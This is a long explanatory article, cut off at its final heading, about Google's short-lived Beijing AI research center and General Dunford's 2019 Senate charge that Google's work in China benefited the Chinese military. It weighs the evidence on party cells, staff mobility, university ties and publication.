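# Google's Beijing AI center and General Dunford's charge that Google's work in China helped its military

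## What the Google AI China Center was and how it ended

The Google AI China Center was a small research group in Beijing that Google announced on 13 December 2017. Its stated purpose was basic research in artificial intelligence, meaning work on general methods rather than a particular product. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the highest-ranking US military officer, told the Senate that Google's work in China benefited the Chinese military. Google later stated, in an undated note added to its original announcement, that the center closed two years after the launch and that the company does no AI research in China. No staff list, budget or catalog of the center's papers is known to be public.

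### Google in China before the center

Google ran a search engine in China until 2010, when it shut the service in a public dispute with the government over the requirement that internet companies filter their content. That year it also disclosed large cyberattacks from China in which it had lost intellectual property, according to Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon* (2019). China later blocked Gmail and the Google Play app store, according to Feng's *Google Launches AI Lab in China* (2017).

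Google still had offices and staff in China. On the day it announced the center, it had about 600 employees there, roughly half of them engineers working on products for the global market, according to a Google spokesman cited in AFP's *Google opens AI centre in China as competition heats up* (2017). Chinese phone makers used its Android operating system. *Google Plans Big AI Push in China* (Vanian, 2017) reported that Google was also promoting TensorFlow, its free software for building machine-learning models, to Chinese programmers, partly to find recruits.

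By then the Chinese government had made AI a national priority. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030 and build a domestic industry worth $150 billion. The think tank MacroPolo, in *Google China 2.0 and the Ethics of AI Engagement* (2018), described the government as one of the largest funders of AI research and a major customer for the results. The science ministry had already picked four companies (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlyTek) as a "national team".

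China pursued the plan alongside military-civil fusion, its national strategy of using civilian technology, firms and universities for military ends. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gave the American interpretation, which was that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, could use anything companies developed commercially in China. The strategy helps explain why American officials came to treat a civilian research group in Beijing as a military matter, though it is not evidence about any one lab.

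### The announcement

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who was then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud computing division, announced the center at a Google developers' conference in Shanghai. She was well known in the field for ImageNet, an annual contest for programs that recognize objects in images. She led the center with Jia Li, a former student of hers who headed research and development for Google Cloud AI. The center seems to have been Fei-Fei Li's idea. She told the Chinese outlet Sina that she had begun planning it soon after starting at Google in January, and had proposed basic research in China while brainstorming with the chief executives of Google and Google Cloud. Pandaily's *Google Puts Female Scientists in Charge of New AI China Center* includes English versions of the interview and her launch speech.

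The written announcement, *Opening the Google AI China Center* (Li, 2017), described a team of AI researchers in Beijing supported by Google China's existing engineers. The team would publish its own work, fund and sponsor conferences and workshops, and work closely with Chinese AI researchers outside the company. In the speech, Li added teaching for students and young researchers, and named Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group, among the teams the center would work with. Google already had AI groups in New York, Toronto, London and Zurich, but this was its first AI center in Asia.

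Li justified the choice of Beijing by pointing to China's AI talent. She wrote that Chinese authors had contributed 43 percent of the content in the top 100 AI journals in 2015, and that Chinese researchers made up most of the winning ImageNet teams of the previous three years. She closed by writing that "the science of AI has no borders", and that neither do its benefits. fDi Intelligence's *Google investment boosts China's AI aspirations* attributed the decision largely to Google's wish to get back into the Chinese market. This is an inference, since Li's announcement doesn't mention restoring search or any other blocked service. Within five weeks of the launch, MacroPolo raised the concern that almost any advance in basic AI research has both civilian and military or security applications.

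Li did not intend to move to Beijing and said she would fly in often on business. Google held all the job interviews in the United States, so candidates living in China had to get a visa and travel there.

### Researchers and engineers

Accounts of the center's size differ because some writers counted its researchers together with Google's other engineers in China. A launch-day report quoted in Fifth Era's *Google to Open Beijing AI Center in Latest Expansion in China* (2017) described "a small group of researchers supported by several hundred China-based engineers". The several hundred match the engineers Google already employed in China, who were working on global products, according to AFP. They were not new hires for the center, and no source shows that they did its research.

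Press coverage soon blurred the distinction between the center's researchers and Google's existing engineers. China Daily's *Google to open AI center in Beijing* said that both the researchers and the hundreds of engineers would be "working there". Design Week's *Google opens first Asian AI research centre in China* described the center as "home to" both the research team and the existing engineering staff. A reader of either article could easily picture an AI laboratory with a staff of hundreds.

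The number of researchers at the center is unknown. Li wrote in December 2017 that Google had "already hired some top experts" and would build the team over the coming months. AFP counted about a dozen AI openings on Google's job board for China. This suggests the center had tens of researchers at most in its early days, but that is a guess from job advertisements, and Google may have hired more people later or left posts unfilled. In its later note, Google called the center "small".

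Even the location has suffered in the retelling. At least two later articles put the center in Shanghai, presumably because Li announced it there.

### What the center produced

Very little in the public record can be traced to the center with confidence. The clearest sign of its activity is Google's *让 AI 触手可及* (2018), a post on the company's Chinese-language blog whose title means roughly "putting AI within reach". The post describes a half-day forum that Google held for more than a thousand people on 18 September 2018, during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Google staff from other teams presented work on diabetic eye disease, surgical video and the search for planets. The post mentions the center only once and includes no research results from it. The mention comes in the account of the closing panel, where Wang Jingtao spoke as one of the center's senior research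 scientists. He discussed the future of AI and how to develop it responsibly with a professor of orthopedics from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, the director of a brain and intelligence laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Google vice president Jay Yagnik.

Apart from the center's two leaders, Wang is the only staff researcher there whom a public source names. His publications hint at what he may have worked on there. His Google Research profile, *Jingtao Wang*, lists papers from 2018 to 2020 on how people read on phones and smartwatches, on software that predicts which topics a learner finds difficult in an online course and recommends review material, and on a mobile game that teaches children to read Hindi. Two papers from 2020 are about teaching Chinese characters. One describes a wall-sized exhibit that uses machine learning to connect modern characters with the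 3,000-year-old script they descend from.

This evidence is indirect, because the profile never mentions the center. Wang came to Google from the University of Pittsburgh, so some of the earlier papers may report work he did there. The two papers on Chinese characters seem more likely to have come from the center, given their date and subject. Even if all the papers came from Beijing, they would show the interests of only one researcher in a group of unknown size.

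Little has been published about the center's partners, either. On 28 June 2018, Tsinghua opened an Institute for Artificial Intelligence at a joint Tsinghua-Google symposium and took on Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior AI researchers, as an adviser. Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google’s Jeff Dean As Advisor* (2018) describes the institute as the university's own and Google as one of several companies due to work with it, along with Tencent and the search firm Sogou. The tie was between Google and Tsinghua, and although Fei-Fei Li attended the symposium, nothing published shows the center taking part in the institute's work.

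NTD's *Google's China Ties in AI Research Eyed* (2019) carried an investigation by The Epoch Times, a newspaper fiercely opposed to the Chinese Communist Party, whose reporters searched Chinese-language media and websites for military links to Google's AI work. The article alleges such links elsewhere in Google's collaborations, but concedes that there was "no information to suggest that the AI center conducted sensitive research". This concession carries some weight because the newspaper had strong reason to report the opposite, though less than it would if the center had left a fuller record to search.

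### Project Maven and Dragonfly

Two other Google projects became public controversies in 2018, and both colored how Americans saw the center.

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI, including Google's TensorFlow, to sort through thousands of hours of drone video. *Why Is Li Feifei Leaving Google's AI Lab?* (Yuan, 2018) reports that some 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google decided to leave the program when its contract ended. In emails that reached the press, Fei-Fei Li had warned colleagues that "weaponized AI" was perhaps the most sensitive topic in the field and that journalists would use it to damage Google. Roll Call reported that several top US officials attacked Google for giving up work for the American military while it pursued AI research in Beijing.

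Dragonfly was Google's code name for a search engine that would have filtered results to satisfy Chinese censors. News of it in August 2018 set off protests inside and outside the company. By December Google had shelved the plan, according to a report in The Intercept (summarized in Brown, 2018, *Google Effectively Ends China Search Engine*). In July 2019 Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president of public policy, told a Senate committee that the company had "terminated" the project (Walsh, 2019, *Google Says China Search Engine Plan 'Terminated'*).

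Dragonfly was a planned consumer product, and the center was a research group. Neither Brown nor Walsh connects the two. But a phrase such as "Google's work in China" could refer to any or all of Dragonfly, the center, the advertising business, and the several hundred engineers.

### The departures and the closure

The center lost its leaders before it was a year old. Google Cloud announced in September 2018 that Fei-Fei Li would step down by the end of the year and return to Stanford, staying on as an adviser. Andrew Moore, a computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon University, took over her post at Google Cloud, according to Lai (2018), in *Google Cloud AI's Chief Scientist Li Feifei to Leave by Year-End*. Google did not say who would run the center. Yuan quoted an anonymous academic outside the company who blamed missed performance targets and perhaps the Maven publicity for Li's departure.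 That is only one source, and Li may have left simply because her sabbatical from Stanford, which began in January 2017, was over.

Jia Li followed in November. Google confirmed her departure to the technology site Synced, which reported it in *Head of R&D Jia Li Leaves Google Cloud AI*. She said she was going to work full-time on AI in healthcare at Stanford. Neither Synced nor Runhua Zhao, a Beijing-based reporter who covered the story for the site TechNode, could learn anything about a successor. So when Dunford testified four months later, the center had no publicly named head.

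In early November 2019, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told a conference in Washington that the company had chosen to limit its operations in China "very carefully", while many of its peers had significant AI operations there. He said Google's work in China consisted of "advertising and work supporting an open source platform". That description does not cover a basic research laboratory, so either the center had already closed or Walker was not counting it. Outsiders had evidently not heard of a closure. The geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor was still debating the laboratory on 12 November, in *Google's AI Work in China Stirs Questions of Allegiance and National Security* (2019), and the opening of the article does not mention a closure.

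Google confirmed the closure in a note that now appears above Li's announcement. It wrote that the center "was disbanded two years later" and added, "We do not conduct AI research in China." The note gives no date or reason for the decision. Exactly two years after the launch would be December 2019, but the phrase could loosely mean any month of that year, and Walker's remarks fit a closure before November somewhat better. No report from the time of the closure has surfaced to settle the date.

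Dunford's charge therefore probably came before the closure, but no source shows that it led Google to close the center. The loss of both leaders, the collapse of Dragonfly, or worsening relations between the United States and China could also explain the decision. These are guesses too, since Google has not given its reasons.

Google stayed in China after it gave up the center. The China Project's *Google parent company Alphabet is back in China (because it never left)* (2020) described continuing business there, including the purchase of data center components. Google's consumer services did not return. In August 2025 a rumor spread on Chinese social media that Google would restore search, Gmail and YouTube that autumn, but the company denied it, according to Caixin's *Google Denies Rumors It Is Resuming Full Services on Chinese Mainland* (2025).

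## What Dunford told the Senate and how Google answered

General Dunford made his charge on 14 March 2019, at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the defense budget, where he testified alongside Patrick Shanahan, the acting secretary of defense. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, raised the subject, and the exchange takes up less than four pages of the transcript.

### The exchange

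Hawley began with a sentence from Shanahan's prepared testimony, *Written Statement for the Record* (Shanahan, 2019). In a passage on technology theft, Shanahan had written that some American companies "voiced ethical qualms" about developing advanced technology with the Defense Department, and that some had even ended their relationships with it, "often while continuing to work with China". He named no company, and Hawley asked him what he was talking about.

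In the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Posture* (2019), Shanahan replied that he thought they were talking about Google, "their support to China, and their lack of support to the Department of Defense". Hawley took this to mean that Google had refused to work with the department. "They haven't refused", Shanahan said, but had decided not to continue doing business with the department "on certain contracts". Hawley then asked whether Google was doing business in China in a way that benefited "our Chinese competitors", and Shanahan answered, "Correct."

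When Hawley asked him to say more, Shanahan talked about the Chinese economy. He said state-owned enterprises made up $5 trillion of it, so civilian technology moved into the military: "It's a direct pipeline." Theft of American technology, he added, sped up the process. His argument was about China as a whole, and he didn't explain how anything Google did there entered the pipeline. Google is not a Chinese state-owned enterprise.

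Hawley repeated that Google was refusing to work with the Defense Department while working in China in a way that "at least indirectly benefits the Chinese government". Shanahan again objected to the word "refuse", but said he saw "a lack of willingness to support DOD programs". Hawley noticed Dunford nodding and invited him to comment.

Dunford said he was nodding at Hawley's point, that Google's work in China "is direct -- is indirectly benefiting the Chinese military". Hawley had spoken of the Chinese government, and Dunford brought in the military. Dunford said he had been "very public on this issue" and had told companies that the Americans were "the good guys". Military leaders knew of "that indirect benefit", he said, and were greatly concerned when industry partners worked in China. He then said that "indirect" might not be "a full characterization of the way it really is" and that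 "it's more of a direct benefit to the Chinese military."

Dunford did not define "indirect" or "direct," or explain why he switched between them. The natural reading is that an indirect benefit reaches the PLA through something like published papers or staff who change jobs, while a direct benefit comes straight from Google's own work. The charge of a direct benefit is much more serious. Dunford may not have meant it for Google alone, since the sentence before it was about "industry partners" in general.

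Nobody in the exchange mentioned the Google AI China Center or cited a paper, project, employee or partner institution through which anything had reached the PLA. "The work that Google is doing in China" could have meant the center or anything else the company did there. Artificial intelligence came up only in Hawley's last question, about how the United States could keep its advantage in the field. Shanahan answered that the new budget doubled the department's investment in it.

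### From "indirectly" to "direct benefit"

Hawley's office published its version, *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs* (2019), the same day. The headline used only the phrase "direct benefit", and the opening sentence attributed the claim to both witnesses. Shanahan had described a direct pipeline from civilian to military technology in China and agreed that Google's business there benefited Chinese competitors, but he had not called the benefit direct.

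The press release reprinted Dunford's answer, including "indirectly", so a careful reader could see that he had used both words. But the office left out the start of the exchange, in which Shanahan said that Google hadn't refused to work with the department, and kept his later, milder objection to the word "refuse".

Journalists connected the testimony to the center. Schogol (2019), in *Dunford*, a report for the military news site Task & Purpose, quoted both versions of the charge and noted that Google was leaving Project Maven, yet had "opened an artificial intelligence center in Beijing". The headline mentioned only the "direct benefit", as did ITPro's headline, *Top US general accuses Google of working to ‘directly benefit’ Chinese military*. A week after the hearing, Defense One's *‘This is Not About Me and Google,’ Says Dunford* (2019) reported that Dunford had told the committee that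 Google's "AI venture in China" was of direct benefit to the PLA. He had not mentioned an AI venture to the committee. The reporters' guess about what he meant was sensible, but the article presented it as part of his testimony.

### Earlier versions of the charge

The guess was sensible partly because Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, had already accused the center by name at a technology conference in Washington on 26 June 2018. He complained that the employees who had protested against Maven were not protesting against the Beijing center. Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) quotes him as saying that whatever went on in the center was "going to be used by the military".

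Work based this on military-civil fusion. He was making a prediction about a group that was six months old and still hiring, and he cites none of its research in either published account of the speech. The second account, Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?*, summarized his view, in the reporter's words, as Google helping the Chinese military "indirectly and inadvertently". Work's own sentence was more sweeping because it covered everything the center did. The same article put the center's staff at "several hundred China-based engineers", repeating the confusion with Google's existing workforce.

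Dunford had begun complaining publicly by 17 November 2018, when he told the Halifax International Security Forum in Canada that he had "a hard time with companies" that worked hard to get into the Chinese market and then didn't want to work with the American military. Schogol quotes him as adding that these companies took part in projects that shared intellectual property with the Chinese, and that this was "synonymous with sharing it with the Chinese military".

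It is unclear whether he mentioned Google that day. The Associated Press presented his remarks as a complaint about American tech companies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Frustrated By Silicon Valley Rejection* (2018) reported that he "pointedly didn't mention Google by name", but a few paragraphs later said he had pointed to Google's work on a censored search engine for China. He may have cited that project, Dragonfly, without naming the company. The article also mentions the center, again with "hundreds of engineers", but as the reporter's background rather than as something Dunford said.

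Dunford returned to the subject on 6 December. Reuters' *Top U.S. general urges Google to work with military* (2018) quoted him as calling it "inexplicable" that companies would make compromises to do business in a country that restricted freedom and took companies' intellectual property. He was presumably referring to these two appearances when he told Hawley that he had been very public about the issue.

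### The Atlantic Council interview

Dunford gave his fullest explanation a week after the hearing. On 21 March 2019 Barbara Starr, CNN's Pentagon correspondent, interviewed him at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and asked him to set out his concerns about Google "with some specificity". The official text is in *Selected Works of General Joseph Francis Dunford, Jr., USMC* (Dunford, 2023), which the Joint Chiefs' history office edited lightly for publication.

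Dunford began with the Chinese political system, leaving Google aside. He said the American military owed its historical advantage to its partnership with industry, and that China's president, Xi Jinping, was now breaking down the barriers between the military and industry in China. A company doing business there, he said, would typically have to accept a Chinese Communist Party cell inside the firm, which would lead to its intellectual property "finding its way to the Chinese military". Because he saw no real difference between the party, the government and the military, he argued that AI ventures in China would help the government control its population and let the PLA take advantage of technology developed in the United States.

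He turned to Google only after that, saying it had attracted attention "because they have an artificial intelligence venture in China". He almost certainly meant the center, though he still didn't name it. He thought it "a reasonable assertion, even in an open venue like this", that the venture "indirectly benefits the Chinese military". He had gone back to the weaker word, "indirectly", without saying why he had used the stronger one in the Senate.

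The remark about an open venue might hint at classified information that he couldn't discuss in public. It might equally mean that he thought the point too obvious to need classified evidence. No classified finding about the center has become public, and the argument he gave did not depend on one.

In the interview, Dunford explained how Google's work could help the Chinese military, which he had not done in his Senate testimony, but he gave no example of it happening. Starr had asked for specifics about Google, and his answer would have applied to almost any foreign technology company with an office in China. He acknowledged this, saying that Google's was "one of many ventures" and "This is not about me and Google." He was worried about the "second- and third-order effects" of American business in China, and he asked several times for a debate about them. This amounts to a warning about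 where such ventures would lead, which is easier to defend than the claim that Google's work was already directly benefiting the PLA.

### Google's denial and the meetings of 27 March

A Google spokesperson replied to the charge, "We are not working with the Chinese military," and said the company was working with the US government, including with the Defense Department on cybersecurity, recruiting and health care. Google first gave this statement to a Wall Street Journal reporter, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*, and repeated it in the following days.

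Google denied working with the PLA, but Dunford had alleged only that the PLA benefited from Google's work. A company can truthfully deny collaborating with an army whose engineers read its papers or hire its former staff. Google also had some outside support on the stronger charge of direct benefit. Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military innovation at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told IEEE Spectrum that there did not seem to be definitive evidence in open sources that Google's activities in China had directly benefited Chinese military technology. She still thought the risk of a benefit was real, and that it was not unique to Google.

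President Trump had meanwhile gone further than Dunford. On 16 March he wrote on Twitter, "Google is helping China and their military, but not the U ..." (reproduced in Gizmodo, 2019). He did not distinguish between direct and indirect benefit, and the word "helping" made the benefit sound deliberate.

On 27 March Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, met Dunford at the Pentagon. Beech, Shepardson and Ali (2019), in *Trump discusses China, 'political fairness' with Google CEO*, reported for Reuters that the US military said Google had asked for the meeting. A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs, Colonel Patrick Ryder, said afterwards that Dunford had shared his concerns about American technology firms in China and about "intellectual property being indirectly shared with the Chinese military". This statement again used the word "indirectly" and was about firms in general. In these public statements,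 Dunford claimed a direct benefit only in his answer to Hawley.

Pichai also met Trump that day, in a meeting that was not on the president's daily schedule, according to Fortune (2019). Trump then tweeted that Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. military, not the Chinese Military". He wrote that they had also discussed "political fairness" and that the meeting had "ended very well!" Trump had accused the company eleven days earlier, and he offered no evidence either time. In its statement about the meeting, Google mentioned American workers, emerging technologies and its commitment to working with the government, but not its research in China.

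Hawley wrote to Pichai the next day, asking him to explain publicly what Google did in China and how the Chinese government and military might benefit. His letter, which appears in *Following Google CEO Meeting with President Trump, Senator Hawley Calls on Google* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2019), did mention the center, calling it "an artificial intelligence facility in Beijing". Hawley took the center as a sign that Google wanted China as a long-term partner.

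The letter also overstated Dunford's testimony. Hawley wrote that Dunford had testified, in response to his questions, that Google's work with Chinese companies "may directly threaten the United States". In the transcript of their exchange, Dunford mentions neither Chinese companies nor a direct threat. Hawley quoted the later remark about party cells accurately. He described Google's projects in China as "lucrative", which fits its advertising business much better than a small group doing basic research.

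### Google's work for the Pentagon

Hawley, Shanahan and Trump each complained both that Google was helping China or its military and that it would not help the Pentagon. Either complaint could be true without the other, and Google's decision to leave Maven is not evidence of what its researchers in Beijing were doing.

The complaint about the Pentagon probably explains why Google got so much of the attention. IEEE Spectrum noted that Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft also had research centers in China, with projects that developed AI applications or trained local engineers. Dunford said he focused on Google because it had an AI venture in China, but that reason would have applied to Amazon too. Amazon, however, was then the favorite to win a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, and its founder, Jeff Bezos,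 had publicly warned against big technology companies turning their backs on the Defense Department.

The description of Google as reluctant had a real basis. Google had responded to the Maven protests by publishing principles for its use of AI, and Pichai had said in June 2018 that the company was "not developing AI for use in weapons". Later that year Google declined to compete for JEDI, citing those principles, according to IEEE Spectrum.

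Still, this was far from a general refusal, as Shanahan had told Hawley. Defense One reported that Google representatives handed out pitch sheets at a special operations industry conference in Tampa in May 2018, within weeks of the employees' letter against Maven. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, headed the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, while he sat on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. None of the three areas of defense work that the spokesperson listed in March 2019 resembled analyzing drone video. Google seems to have wanted the Defense Department as a customer while keeping some distance from combat.

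Google has since moved much closer to the U.S. military. In February 2025 it dropped from its AI principles the pledge not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violated international norms. That July the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to help it develop AI for national security missions, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). The contract documents became public after The Intercept sued for them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes four agreements worth up to $200 million each, under which the companies were to build prototypes for purposes including "warfighting," automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence.

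The American military now uses Google's AI every day. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that runs on Google's Gemini models, with 80,000 users. Six months later it had 1.5 million daily users, according to Constantin (2026), *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. In May 2026 the War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with Google and seven other companies to put their AI on its classified networks.

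Some of the old opposition inside Google survives. A director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June 2026 (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Gemini was still on GenAI.mil at the end of August, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

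## Whether the center could have helped the Chinese military

Dunford's charge holds only if the center produced knowledge or skills of some military value, these reached the PLA, and the PLA could not have got them just as easily elsewhere. His public explanations dealt almost entirely with how technology passes from companies to the army. He said little about what the center produced or whether China needed it.

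The PLA could benefit indirectly from Google's work without the company knowing about it or having any dealings with the PLA. A Google researcher in Beijing could publish a better way to train neural networks (the layered programs behind most modern AI), a Chinese university could adapt it, and a military institute could use the adapted version in a drone. This would be an indirect benefit if the PLA would otherwise have gotten the method later or not at all.

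To be direct, a benefit must also reach the military without an intermediary, as it would through joint research with PLA scientists or a sale to the army. Google need not intend the benefit, since the military would also benefit directly if its hackers copied unpublished work from the company's computers.

### Military value

Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese technology, made the general case for the first premise in MacroPolo's 2018 essay on the center. He argued that most AI products, though they vary widely, run on deep neural networks, so an improvement to the networks can improve all of them. The advances that let the AlphaGo program beat the world champion at the board game Go could also help security cameras recognize faces in a crowded train station. Sheehan expected Google to keep the center from selling anything to the Chinese security services, if only to avoid a scandal.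 But he thought research was much harder to contain than products, and that any "firewall" Google built around it would be permeable.

This is a good argument, but it applies equally to Google's laboratories in Toronto and Zurich. It also concerns what research could be used for. So few papers can be traced to the center that nobody has been able to name a result of military value. Even the strongest candidates, Wang Jingtao's two papers on teaching Chinese characters, probably have little military value.

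Sheehan was also writing mainly about surveillance, which in China is largely police work. Dunford treated the party, the government and the military as one. That may fairly describe who holds power in China, but it doesn't make surveillance tools, such as face-recognition systems in train stations, weapons.

### Party cells

Dunford's main argument was about Communist Party cells. He said a company in China would typically have to accept one, and that the military would get the company's intellectual property through it.

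He was broadly right about the requirement. Article 19 of the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), the version in force when he spoke, provides for a party organization in each company and requires the company to give it "the necessary conditions" for its activities. The rule covers foreign-owned companies but not representative offices, according to Laband's *Fact Sheet*, a guide from the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies. The party's constitution sets the threshold for forming one at three party members.

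Google probably passed that threshold. It had about 600 employees in China when it announced the center, and Defense One reported Dunford's estimate that 6 percent of the population belonged to the party. At that rate, about 36 of the employees would have been members. Whether the center had a cell is unknown. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Must Put a Ban on Google Helping China* (2019), an opinion article that sided with Dunford, reported that Google had not replied when asked.

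The other half of Dunford's claim, that a cell leads to the loss of intellectual property, has much weaker support. Article 19 gives a cell no right to see a company's research. Laband writes that the party constitution tells cells in private companies to check that the company obeys the law and to oversee bodies such as the trade union, but specifies no role in management. In state-owned enterprises, by contrast, party groups discuss and decide major business. The "direct pipeline" that Shanahan described to the Senate Armed Services Committee fits those enterprises better than it fits a unit of Google.

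Practice may differ from the rules. Reuters reported in 2017 that party organizations existed in nearly 70 percent of China's 1.86 million private companies, and that many executives had long considered the requirement symbolic. By then some foreign companies were under pressure to rewrite the terms of their joint ventures. *The Chinese Communist Party's influence over businesses* (Almén and Carlsson, 2025), a study for two Swedish research institutes, reviewed the law and earlier research and included interviews with representatives of Swedish companies. It found plenty of research showing that party cells affect how private Chinese companies are run, but no evidence so far of the same pattern in foreign-owned ones. Companies wholly owned by foreigners had also faced less pressure than joint ventures.

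*The New Challenge of Communist Corporate Governance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, however, argues that the party's influence on companies is deeper and less visible than people commonly assume. Almén and Carlsson themselves cite Joerg Wuttke, a former president of the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, who was "stunned" that some foreign companies gave party cells a say in operations even though the law did not require it. The Swedish managers also had reason to play the matter down, because they wanted to keep doing business in China.

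Most of this dispute is about who makes a company's decisions, but Dunford worried about information leaking out. One of the Swedish interviews is more relevant to that worry. The owner of a small company, where about a third of the staff were party members, had agreed to set up a party cell and had no idea what it reported to the local party committee. But the owner thought that even before there was a cell, an employee would have answered a senior party figure's questions about the business.

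If that is right, the party's hold over individual employees matters more than the cell does. A cell might make it easier to find the right person to ask, but a researcher could pass on information without one. Dunford's underlying concern could therefore be valid even if the cell he cited is incidental. No public evidence shows that anyone at the center passed research to the party or the PLA, through a cell or otherwise.

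### Staff who changed employers

People can legally carry knowledge out of a laboratory. MacroPolo noted in 2018 that the founders of four leading Chinese face-recognition companies, SenseTime, Face++, DeepGlint and Yitu, all had research experience at top American AI labs, among them Microsoft's in Beijing, MIT and Google Research. The law limits what researchers can take with them when they leave, but someone who has solved a basic problem for one employer doesn't need the old files to solve it again for the next, using different data.

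The center's two leaders left for Stanford, but almost nothing is known about where its other researchers went. Any who were still there when Google disbanded the group and wanted to stay in Beijing would have needed new jobs, and Chinese technology companies were the obvious places to look. Closing the center may therefore have spread its researchers' skills through Chinese industry faster than keeping it open would have.

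Even so, working for a Chinese company does not necessarily mean working for the PLA. Elsa Kania, the Center for a New American Security analyst who had commented on Dunford's testimony that spring, told the Los Angeles Times in August 2019 that even many Chinese companies were not "excited to work with the military". She thought military work was a poor use of effort for a company facing strong commercial competition. The newspaper's interviews suggest that Chinese technology workers had fewer personal scruples than their American counterparts. One 26-year-old said that association with the government was "somehow more honorable" in China.

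### Partner universities

Google's work with Chinese universities gave critics something more specific to cite, though little of it was clearly done by the center. Fei-Fei Li visited Tsinghua on 4 April 2018 as the center's director, met the university's president, and discussed "potential cooperation in AI research" with senior academics, according to Tsinghua University's *Google Representative Visits Tsinghua* (2018). In June, Synced reported that the center had been "actively expanding partnerships" with Peking University and the University of Science and Technology of China, but neither account describes a research project.

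Other ties, like the one with Tsinghua's AI institute, were with Google as a company rather than with the center. Fudan University in Shanghai signed a two-year agreement with Google in 2018 for a joint laboratory on AI, data science and mobile applications and an exchange center for Chinese and American students, according to Yicai Global. A second Yicai Global article attributed the agreement to Google China's education division, which had been working with Chinese schools and universities since 2006 and would also support Fudan's teaching. The agreement sounds more like part of Google's long-standing university outreach than a project of the center.

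The Daily Beast's article also included a more alarming claim from Brandon Weichert, a national security analyst, who said that Google had expressed interest in putting money and staff into a quantum computing center in Anhui province that had close links to the PLA. The article cites no document or named official for this. Even if Weichert was right, Google's interest in another organization's quantum center is not evidence about AI research in Beijing.

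Universities were also central to Kania's assessment. She had found no definitive public evidence of a direct benefit, but in the same interview with IEEE Spectrum she called it "noteworthy" that Google's current and potential partners included Tsinghua and Fudan, which were "involved in and committed to" military-civil fusion. She saw a "real risk" that included technology transfer and help in developing talent.

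Kania did not call for an end to such partnerships, which other companies and universities also had. She considered the openness of American research, including its partnerships with Chinese institutions, a great competitive advantage, and she suspected that the party's urge to control China's technology companies might hold back their innovation. But she wanted Americans to consider, when choosing Chinese partners, how far academic and military research in China were merging.

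Kania's evidence supports only a claim of risk. A university's commitment to military-civil fusion makes it more likely that its partners' ideas will reach the PLA, but she did not trace any idea from Google through Tsinghua or Fudan to a military project. For the center, nobody has published even a list of joint projects from which to start such tracing.

### Google employees and PLA scientists

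No one has shown that the best-documented contact between Google's staff and the PLA involved the center. A paper related to AI from January 2019, two months before Dunford testified, listed a Google employee and a PLA scientist among its five authors. In *The Chinese Military and Exploitation of Western Technology Firms* (2019), Alex Joske, then a researcher at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, identified the lead author as Guan Naiyang of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

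Guan specialized in non-negative matrix factorization, a technique that breaks a large table of numbers into smaller ones to reveal recurring patterns, such as the topics in a collection of documents. As a doctoral student he had worked on three PLA projects in online surveillance and intelligence collection. Joske established that at least one of them, on analyzing intelligence from the internet, used the same kind of technology as the paper. Guan told a PLA newspaper in 2016 that he wanted to help with "propelling artificial intelligence toward the battlefield".

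Joske also described two scientists from the same military university who spent time at a Princeton laboratory in 2018. Their supervisor there, who was also a senior research scientist at Google, worked with them on computer vision. Other papers by the two visitors dealt with detecting targets against sea-surface clutter and automatically recognizing objects such as planes.

These cases come closer to a direct benefit than anything known about the center, because Google employees worked with PLA scientists in person or on the same paper, but they do not show that the PLA gained a capability. Joske does not say what the Google employee contributed to Guan's paper or where that employee worked, and the Princeton collaboration took place in New Jersey. Joske also wrote that there was no evidence of a direct relationship between Google and the PLA.

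Google was answering Dunford when it denied working with the Chinese military, and Joske quotes no separate response about the paper. Google could have been sincere and still have missed something. Joske complained that technology companies without clear policies and internal oversight may have employees who work with the PLA without the company intending it.

### Publication and theft

Open publication is the surest way for research to reach the PLA, and the center's location mattered least for this route. Closing a laboratory in Beijing would do little to stop it. Li promised that the center would publish its work, and military scientists could read those papers just as they could read papers from Google's other laboratories. Sheehan expected breakthroughs in Berkeley, California, to end up strengthening some part of China's surveillance technology without any researcher changing jobs.

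Theft was a real danger for Google, which had lost intellectual property in attacks from China that it disclosed in 2010. Those attacks came about eight years before the center opened, so they did not depend on it. The Daily Beast took them as proof that any research Google did in China would end up with the party and the government. The center might have created more opportunities for theft, depending on how much of Google's unpublished code its researchers could reach. Google has not said how much they could reach, and no public report describes a theft from the center.

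### The ResNet case

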